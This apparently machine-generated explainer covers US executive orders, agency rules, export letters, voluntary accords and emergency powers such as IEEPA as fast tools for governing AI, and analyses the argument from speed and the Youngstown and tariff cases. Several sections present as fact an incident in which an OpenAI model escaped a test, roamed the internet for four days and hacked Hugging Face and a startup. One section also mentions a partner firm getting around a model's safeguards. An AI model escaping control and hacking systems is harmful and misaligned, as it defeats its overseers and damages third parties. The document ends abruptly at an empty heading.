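# Executive and Emergency Powers as Fast Instruments for Governing AI

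## How governments can bind AI companies without a new statute

A new legal duty on companies usually starts as a bill in a legislature, but since 2023 the United States government has done much of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) through the executive branch, which includes the president, the federal departments, and the agencies that write and enforce detailed regulations. An executive instrument is any binding or persuasive act that the executive can take without a new statute. Examples include an order to federal departments, a regulation, a letter to a single firm, and a pledge that chief executives sign at the White House. Penalties range from criminal to none, so it matters which instrument the government picks, whom it binds, and who can undo it.

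### Statutes and delegated power

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the US, both houses of Congress pass a bill and the president normally signs it. The resulting statute binds everyone it covers, including the government. It is also hard to undo. Only a later enactment can alter a statute, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the office that briefs Congress. Courts can strike a statute down if it conflicts with the Constitution.

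The federal statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" has already survived a sharp change of policy. It comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and is now in the U.S. Code. President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Donald Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, but three days later he signed a new AI order that used the same definition.

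Congress also uses statutes to hand authority to the executive within stated limits. Lawyers call this delegated power, and most of the binding instruments described here depend on it. (In the European Union, legislators hand comparable powers to the European Commission.)

### Executive orders

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution never mentions such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that the power exists. Richards traces it back to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. What an order can legally do depends on the source of the president's authority, which can be Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or a delegation from Congress. Presidents tend to claim both at the start of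 an order. Trump's most recent major AI order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by invoking "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". Courts decide whether the president actually has the authority claimed.

Executive orders mostly bind officials. The Congressional Research Service (2001) quotes a 1957 House committee study, which found that orders generally govern the conduct of officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. The president has no authority over private citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists nine tasks in Order 14409, eight of them with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, and all nine are assigned to federal bodies. The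 government asks AI developers for up to 30 days to examine a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before they release it to other trusted partners, but developers can decline. Biden's Order 14110 also worked mostly through officials. For instance, it gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish guidelines for safe AI development. One part of it, however, applied directly to companies, under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

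Nobody outside the government has to see a draft order. Under a procedure President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office, then to the Attorney General, who checks its form and legality, then to the Office of the Federal Register, which checks for typographical errors, and then to the president. Interested agencies comment along the way, and Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common. Presidents face no penalty for skipping any of this, and they have skipped it for some important orders.

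An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but that president or any later one can revoke it just as simply, by signing another. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, and a court can strike down an unlawful one. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice saying that employees need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009.

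Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. In January 2025, after revoking Order 14110, Trump had to instruct officials to review the actions agencies had taken under that order. Where officials found a conflict with the new policy, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind the action, "or propose" doing so, according to the text in the U.S. Code notes. The instruction includes "propose" because an agency often can't cancel its own regulations immediately.

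Presidents also issue proclamations and memoranda. The difference from an executive order is one of form, and the same two sources of authority apply.

### Agency rules

An agency rule is a regulation that a department or agency writes under delegated power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), a rule that Congress has authorised can bind the public with the same force as a statute. Agencies also publish policy statements, interpretations of existing law and other material, none of which has the force of law.

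The US government usually regulates by issuing rules. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted more than 27,000 rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Of these, 1,177 were "major", which roughly means they affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and states its legal authority for the rule. Anyone with an interest can then submit written data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days later, and major rules generally have to wait 60 days. Drafting the rule, taking comments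 and responding to them add to that time.

Rules tend to outlast executive orders mainly because an agency generally has to follow the same steps to repeal or amend a rule as to make one. It must propose the change, take comments on it and then finalize it, while a new president can cancel a predecessor's order in an afternoon. Congress can also reject a rule by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, and courts can throw out a rule that an agency made unlawfully.

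### Good cause and the interim final rule

When agencies bypass this procedure, they normally combine a legal ground for skipping the proposal and comments with a particular form of published rule.

The legal ground is the good-cause exception, which lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, and explains in the rule itself, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to GAO, agencies tend to cite "impracticable" when they face a pressing statutory deadline or other time limit, "unnecessary" for technical corrections and rules whose content Congress has already set, and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies or when public safety is at risk. Agencies often cite more than one of these reasons.

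An interim final rule takes effect on publication. The agency collects comments afterwards and typically promises to answer them in a later, superseding rule. That rule may never come, and until it does, the interim rule binds companies like any other. According to an American Action Forum analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, agencies had issued no superseding rule for 69% of interim final rules under Obama and 82% in the first Trump administration.

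GAO reviewed the 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them, or 71%. For most of the others, they relied on a different exception or on a statute that waived the procedure. One exception covers rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, which matters for any technology that a government treats as a security concern. Outside the two peak pandemic years, agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without a proposal. They issued 55 in response to COVID-19.

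Courts decide whether an agency had good cause, and they read the exception narrowly. A threat to public safety can justify skipping notice and comment, but the agency has to document the threat in its record. In January 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to let makers of heavy-duty diesel engines keep selling engines that failed an emissions standard if they paid a penalty. Competitors sued, and in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had met none of the three criteria for good cause and threw out the rule. An agency is safer if it takes comments after publication and then issues a final rule, because a court may treat the lack of earlier notice and comment as a harmless error.

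Agencies can also try to use the same exception to repeal rules. The Congressional Research Service records that on April 9, 2025, Trump directed agency heads to invoke good cause when repealing regulations they considered unlawful.

### Directives to a single company

Besides making rules that cover everyone in a category, some agencies can impose a duty on one named company. The most important example for AI is export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs most of this system. It can send a company an "is-informed letter" to notify it that a particular transaction now needs a licence, even if no published rule requires one.

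The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) says that each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, how the bureau will judge applications, and how to apply. A letter binds only its recipient. A recipient that goes ahead without the licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other licence breach. The guidance describes no public procedure for issuing or withdrawing a letter.

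The bureau also sends softer letters, and a company has to be able to tell them apart. It sends a "red flag" letter, for example, to warn a company that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. The letter creates no new licence requirement, but the company has to resolve the concern before it ships. If it ignores the warning and ships without a licence, the bureau will count this against it in any later enforcement case.

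The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send companies is-informed letters before it issues a general rule. In 2022 it sent them to chip companies ahead of its October 7 rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer cited in the article complained that the letters cover items that aren't on any public control list, and that one company may receive a letter while its competitor does not.

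### Voluntary commitments and public appeals

Officials can also ask companies to make commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

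The same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order deals with vocabulary and has legal force only inside the government, while the accord, which covers how companies control their most powerful models, has no legal force.

### The ladder of instruments

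The slower instruments are generally more durable, but they don't always have more legal force. For example, breaking the terms of an is-informed letter can be a crime, while many executive orders, which take longer to issue, require nothing of a company.

| Instrument | How it comes about | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs | Everyone within its terms | A later statute or a court ruling |
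| Rule after notice and comment | Proposal, comments, final rule, then a wait | Everyone the rule covers | The same procedure again, Congress or a court |
| Interim final rule | The agency publishes first and takes comments later | Everyone the rule covers | A superseding rule, Congress or a court |
| Executive order | The president signs | Agencies; companies only through a power in a statute or the Constitution | Another order, a court, or Congress where it delegated the power |
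| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Department writes to one company | The recipient | The department withdraws it |
| Voluntary accord | Companies sign | Nobody in law | A signatory stops complying |
| Public appeal | An official speaks | Nobody | The official drops the subject |

### Main executive actions on AI since October 2023

The notes in the U.S. Code, the administration's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) list most of the actions up to early June 2026. The Congressional Research Service covers the other measures of spring and summer 2026, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) covers the events of September 2026.

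- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- January 14, 2025: Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan within 180 days.
- July 2025: Trump issues the AI Action Plan and signs an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.
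- July 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14318 on data centres, which revokes Order 14141, and Executive Order 14320 on AI exports.
- November 24, 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, by executive order.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The administration publishes its National Policy Framework for AI.
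- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on AI for national security.
- June 2026: The administration requires Anthropic to suspend model access.
- August 1, 2026: Agencies reach their deadline for the voluntary frameworks under Order 14409.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump signs the order on terminology.

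## The argument from speed, premise by premise

Most of the fast instruments are fast because they leave out a vote, a public comment period or a published rule. People who defend them usually point to the pace of AI. Set out in full, their argument runs like this:

1. AI capability changes faster than statutes do.
2. The executive can act faster than a legislature.
3. Delay costs more than a mistaken order.
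4. The executive knows enough to act.
5. Therefore the executive should act first.

The reasoning is much older than AI. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended what he called prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good without the direction of the law "and sometimes even against it". Locke thought rulers needed this power partly because a legislature isn't always in session and is usually "too numerous, and so too slow", and partly because lawmakers can't foresee every accident. In his example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading, even though the law protects the house. The ruler's discretion covers such cases "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it".

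A US president has less discretion than Locke's ruler because a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. But the modern argument has the same structure as Locke's, including the assumption that the legislature will eventually act.

### Capability changes faster than statutes

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even after a bill passes, it may not take effect right away. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft circulating in December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

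Technology often moves too quickly for laws and regulators to adapt, which scholars of technology regulation call the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that AI makes the problem worse. Developers may not know at first what their own models can do. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, so progress could accelerate. Institutions also tend to misjudge exponential growth. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

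One objection is that a statute doesn't have to keep pace with the technology if Congress writes it broadly enough. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, and Biden could still invoke it against AI companies in 2023. On this view, the problem is narrow, detailed statutes, and the remedy is to write broader ones.

The political scientist William Scheuerman writes in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) that abstract constitutional phrases like "cruel and unusual punishment" can last for centuries, but that somebody has to keep deciding what they mean as circumstances change, and at some point a new interpretation amounts to a new rule. Similarly, if Congress leaves the details of a statute open so that it will last, an agency or the president fills them in, subject to the courts. Broad drafting therefore deals with the pacing problem by giving the executive more to decide,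 which is close to what the argument from speed recommends.

### The executive acts faster than a legislature

The classic source for this premise is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), written to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton wrote that one man acting alone generally shows more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group, and that these qualities diminish as the number of people grows.

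Hamilton was mainly arguing about how many people should run the executive, though. He wanted a single president and opposed both a pair of equal magistrates and a president who needed a council's agreement. In a legislature, however, he thought quick decisions were "oftener an evil than a benefit". He conceded that quarrels between parties sometimes block good plans, but he thought they also promote deliberation and check the excesses of the majority. So Hamilton supports the claim that a president is faster than Congress, but he gives no reason to move lawmaking to the faster branch.

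Scheuerman doubts that even the claim about speed still holds. The modern executive is a collection of administrative units that often compete with one another, and it can take a long time to do simple tasks. Order 14110, with its 270-day deadline for safety guidelines, fits that description. Legislatures have also lost one old reason for being slow. Members once spent days travelling to meet and could wait weeks for news, but large numbers of people can now exchange views almost instantly.

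The premise holds for certain instruments. On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., the AI developer Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). No legislature works that fast. A claim that "the executive is fast" therefore needs to specify the instrument.

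It also matters that Congress is slow to agree on bills, not to write them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, within days of the news that an OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked a startup. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), however, describes a House Speaker who said that AI companies could regulate themselves, a president who called the issue a "hoax", and a Republican senator who disputed that label but still wanted industry to take the lead.

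Some of the executive's speed comes from not having to win these people over. A defender of executive action can reply that the victims of a dangerous model won't care why Congress was late. That is a good answer in an emergency, when Congress has had no chance to consider the matter, but a much weaker one when Congress has considered a proposal and rejected it.

Scheuerman's larger worry is that speed will shift power to the executive whether or not anyone makes a good case for it. If people believe the executive is best equipped to act quickly, and social and economic life rewards rapid responses, the executive will look like the natural body to adapt the law. Presidents who want more power gain from using crises, or even manufacturing them, because emergencies seem to call for the speed that people attribute to presidents. Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of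 Time* (2004) extends the point to the separation of powers, under which legislatures and courts were supposed to be slower and more thoughtful.

It is unclear how far acceleration has enlarged executive authority. Scheuerman said in 2002 that only systematic empirical research could show whether it had. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on democracy and speed, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen writes that the wider theory of social acceleration still lacks causal and empirical precision.

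### Delay costs more than a mistaken order

The best evidence for this premise comes from incidents that unfold over days. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, getting into at least four publicly available services as part of that effort. Lieu was a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, so his office was arguing for its passage. Still, no ordinary legislative process could have produced a new rule in four days.

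Mistaken regulation can also do great harm. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. They think overregulation arguably kept out a cheap, clean source of energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They also warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so a bad start can be hard to correct.

A defender of fast orders can reply that if governments are bad at predicting technology, they might do better to make their early mistakes in a form that they can undo quickly. The premise then depends on how long an error lasts. In another of Winter and Bullock's examples, the personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 mostly obsolete soon after Congress passed it, but because the Act was a statute, only Congress could amend it.

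A simple calculation makes this clearer. **The numbers here are invented for illustration.** Suppose that an order would completely stop some danger, if the danger is real. Acting now beats waiting for a statute if

p × h × (days saved) > (1 − p) × c × (days to correct an error)

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, h is the harm it does each day, and c is the daily cost of an order that turns out to be a mistake. The left side is the expected harm the order prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of being wrong. Harm and cost need the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

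Let p be 0.05, h be 10 and c be 5, and suppose the order arrives 300 days before a statute would. The left side, the expected benefit, is 0.05 × 10 × 300 = 150. If the government takes 18 days to correct a mistake, the right side is 0.95 × 5 × 18 = 85.5, so the government should act. If correction takes 448 days, the right side is 2,128, about fourteen times the expected benefit. The two sides are equal if correction takes about 32 days (150 ÷ 4.75).

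The same formula gives the probability of real danger above which an order is justified. That threshold is about 3% if the government can correct a mistake in 18 days and about 43% if correction takes 448 days, so an executive that can reverse itself quickly can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

The model treats harm as a steady daily amount, so it handles a single irreversible disaster badly. It assumes that a justified order does no harm, although shutting off a useful AI model hurts its users even when the danger is real. It also assumes that the official is honest, but an official who wants to punish a company can claim that p is high and has no reason to hurry the correction.

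If Congress never acts, there is no statute to wait for, and the "days saved" grow without limit. Any order that prevents some harm will then eventually pass the test, as long as the government corrects mistakes within a fixed time. The less Congress does, the stronger the case for bypassing it becomes, and an order meant to fill a gap becomes the permanent rule. The formula therefore can't justify a permanent measure, though it can help with a temporary one.

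### The executive knows enough to act

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the general case for this premise in *The Most Knowledgeable Branch*. He argues that the executive has extraordinary advantages in gathering information and will often know "immeasurably more" than legislators or judges. Its internal checks also reduce the risk of factual error, though they don't eliminate it. He therefore thinks it often makes sense to give the executive considerable discretion, within constitutional limits.

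*A Price of Greater Executive Discretion*, a Regulatory Review response to a symposium on executive discretion co-hosted by the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, objects that such discussions may confuse the executive branch's discretion with the president's authority. Congress often gives a power to a particular agency, whose specialists have the relevant knowledge. If the White House takes over the decision, often out of public view, the president gets the deference that the specialists earned.

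AI raises a further difficulty because much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies, whereas everybody can see the fire in Locke's example. In the June 2026 case, the government acted after a partner company demonstrated a way around one model's safeguards. Officials considered the flaw grave, but Anthropic said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

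Defenders can answer that the executive only has to know more than the alternatives, and Congress knows no more about an unreleased model. The comparison is probably right, but it doesn't show that either branch knows enough to ban something. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their knowledge first, by recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and getting information from companies. They expect this to take years and think a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will start too late.

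Their argument supports early but limited executive action. A government that knows little has good reason to require information, since a mistaken reporting duty (for which c is small in the formula) usually does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown. An order to withdraw a model needs far better evidence.

### The executive should act first

Even if all four premises are true, they only support taking executive action before legislation. In September 2026 Trump went further, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, as Roll Call reported. On that view, executive action would replace legislation.

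Locke saw the danger in prerogative and repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The people let a good ruler act without law because the results are good, and a worse successor then treats those actions as precedent. Locke also asked who should judge whether a ruler has used prerogative properly. He answered that there is "no judge on earth" where the legislature depends on the ruler even to meet, and that the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. Americans have milder remedies, since Congress meets without the president's permission and courts can strike down an unlawful order.

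Hamilton was less worried about concentrated power because he thought a single executive would be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected" than a group, whose members could blame one another. But that scrutiny depends on the public being able to find out what the executive did and why, and Hamilton had listed secrecy among the executive's strengths. When Rozenshtein wrote about the Anthropic letter three days after it arrived, the government had not made its legal basis public.

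Locke offers a way to keep the speed and reduce the danger. He says that a people who define part of the prerogative by law take nothing from the ruler, who held that power only for their good. A legislature can do this before an emergency by deciding who may act, on what evidence and for how long. The SAFE AI Act draft goes some way towards this. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill, the executive would still move first in a crisis, but under terms that Congress had already set.

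## When a president has authority to bind a company

An executive order can be well timed, inexpensive and based on good evidence but still be unlawful. Its legality doesn't depend on whether it does more good than harm. It depends on whether the Constitution or a statute gives the official the power to take that particular action, and whether the official has met the conditions attached to that power. When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had put on most imports, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it decided only whether the law let him impose them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the justices claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs".

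### The steel seizure

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were hours away from a national strike. President Harry Truman feared that troops would run short of weapons, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

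According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Truman had a lawful alternative in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which let him order the workers back for eighty days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people saw it as anti-labour. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and relied instead on the president's own constitutional powers.

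Courts still use the test from a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by conceding that broad, undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers". Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* gives the three categories that Jackson went on to describe:

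- Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
- The president acts against what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is then at its weakest, and the action survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

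Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes, and while writing Taft–Hartley it had considered and rejected a power to seize plants.

No federal statute sets up a licensing system for frontier models or forbids the president to create one. An order creating one on the president's constitutional power alone would therefore probably fall in the twilight zone. A bill that dies in committee doesn't usually change the category, because Congress can fail to act for many reasons. Presidents try to get into the first category by citing a statute, and the lawsuit is then about whether the statute covers what they did.

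### How judges read an old statute

The statutes that presidents cite for AI measures tend to be decades old, and their wording rarely makes clear whether they authorize those measures. Until recently, under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of it, even if the judges preferred a different one.

The Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute's best reading is, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, for instance by telling it to define a term, and judges then check that the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. *Loper Bright* therefore poses little legal risk to an AI rule based on a clear grant of discretion, but a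 rule that needs a generous reading of a 1950 or 1977 statute is much more vulnerable in court than it was before the decision.

The major questions doctrine goes further and counts statutory ambiguity against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) describes it as requiring "clear congressional authorization" when the executive claims a power of extraordinary breadth or of great economic and political significance. Courts are even more suspicious when the executive finds the power in an old statute that had never been used that way. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt under a claimed power to "waive or modify" loan rules, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people under a claimed power to ensure safe workplaces.

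A compulsory licence for every frontier model, based on general words in an old statute, would closely resemble those cases, but a survey asking a few companies about their safety tests would not. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the statutes that might support tracking and licensing of advanced AI. They thought existing law could not support a comprehensive system, although several statutes could support parts of one.

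### Declared emergencies

Some of the broadest powers in federal law are available only after the president declares a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president has to specify which statutory powers the government will use, publish the declaration in the Federal Register and keep records of the rules that follow. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. Dozens of emergencies are still in force, including one Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis.

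The powers themselves come from other statutes. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Bullock and colleagues cite a 2021 count by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, in which IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These powers bind companies directly, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

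Congress can end an emergency, but it needs far more votes than it once did. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses do this by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't use such resolutions to control the executive, and Congress later changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if every senator votes, 34 can keep an emergency in force.

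Congress tried to end an emergency in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a border wall. Both houses passed a resolution, Trump vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two thirds needed to override him. In April 2023, Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which the White House had already planned to end the following month. Congress succeeds mainly when the president is willing to end the emergency. Members of the president's party also have little reason to force a vote, since an emergency continues without one.

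### Emergency and urgency

In the legal sense, an emergency is a status that the president declares under a statute, and the declaration makes particular powers available. Urgency is a reason to act soon, but it does not give the president any additional powers by itself.

Part of Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, used emergency powers, although Biden did not declare an AI emergency. In the order's opening section, he wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely. In his letter to Congress, which accompanies the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based new duties for cloud companies on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared eight and a half years earlier, in April 2015, over malicious hacking from abroad.

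AI-assisted hacking is a good test of the distinction because the government foresaw it. The 2023 order listed automated discovery of software flaws and evasion of human control among the dangers of advanced models. In July 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked another company. The escape was an emergency while the model was loose, but the general danger was not, because Congress had had almost three years to decide what developers should do to prevent such an escape and who could order a shutdown.

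An AI crisis can be an emergency even if people expected it. A president may still need emergency powers to respond, but foresight weakens the case for using those powers to write standing rules.

The law is unclear about when a threat counts as an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires an unusual and extraordinary threat, but it does not require that the threat be sudden or that Congress lacked time to act. Justice Jackson had warned in 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". In 2025 Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent". Something that happens every year hardly seems unusual, but the Supreme Court never ruled on that question, and the government argued that courts could not review the declaration at all.

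IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source is a firmer limit. An AI attack on American networks by a foreign intelligence service would easily meet it. But IEEPA is a poor fit if an American company's model escapes from the company's own test, because the threat, however serious, is domestic. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might fill some of this gap, since it allows the government to seize or shut down certain electronic "devices" in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use this power.

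### The tariff ruling

Trump was the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs. In 2025 he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), he used the tariffs to pressure other countries over his foreign policy aims.

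Small businesses and a group of states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority noted that the provision contains nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

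The government also argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to do something milder, such as taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff is different in kind because it raises revenue, which none of the other IEEPA powers does.

The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett thought it ruled out the tariffs, and they refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA ruled out the tariffs without the doctrine. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that IEEPA clearly covered tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes. Because only three justices supported the part of the opinion about major questions, that part is not binding precedent.

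### What the ruling means for AI measures

After the ruling, a president can't use IEEPA to charge foreign customers a fee for using American AI models if the fee is really a tax. But most of the AI measures proposed under IEEPA would block transactions, require licences or collect information rather than raise money. The Supreme Court described the verbs in IEEPA as covering actions to sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes an American cloud company with customers abroad. The majority expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power.

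Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the government might use IEEPA to make AI companies pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The statute's text gives this some support, because it lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". But nobody had used IEEPA to create a general safety regime for a new technology, and Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett treated fifty years without an IEEPA tariff as evidence against the power to impose one. A licensing scheme would probably need votes from at least some of the other six justices, most likely the three dissenters, given their view of foreign affairs statutes.

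A purely domestic AI order might do worse in court. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have joined major questions rulings on domestic regulation, including the student-debt case, and they objected to applying the doctrine in the tariff case largely because it involved foreign affairs. A president who stretched an ordinary domestic statute to license AI models could face six justices willing to demand clear authorisation from Congress.

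Winning in court can also take a long time. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings during the appeals, and the Supreme Court's decision came 324 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. By comparison, Truman lost the steel mills in 55 days. A president who loses in court can also continue the policy under a different statute. After the ruling, Trump proclaimed new tariffs under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that caps them at 15% and 150 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had earlier told a court that this section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. An AI company that defeats an order under IEEPA could likewise face a similar restriction under export-control law.

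### The cloud-provider rule

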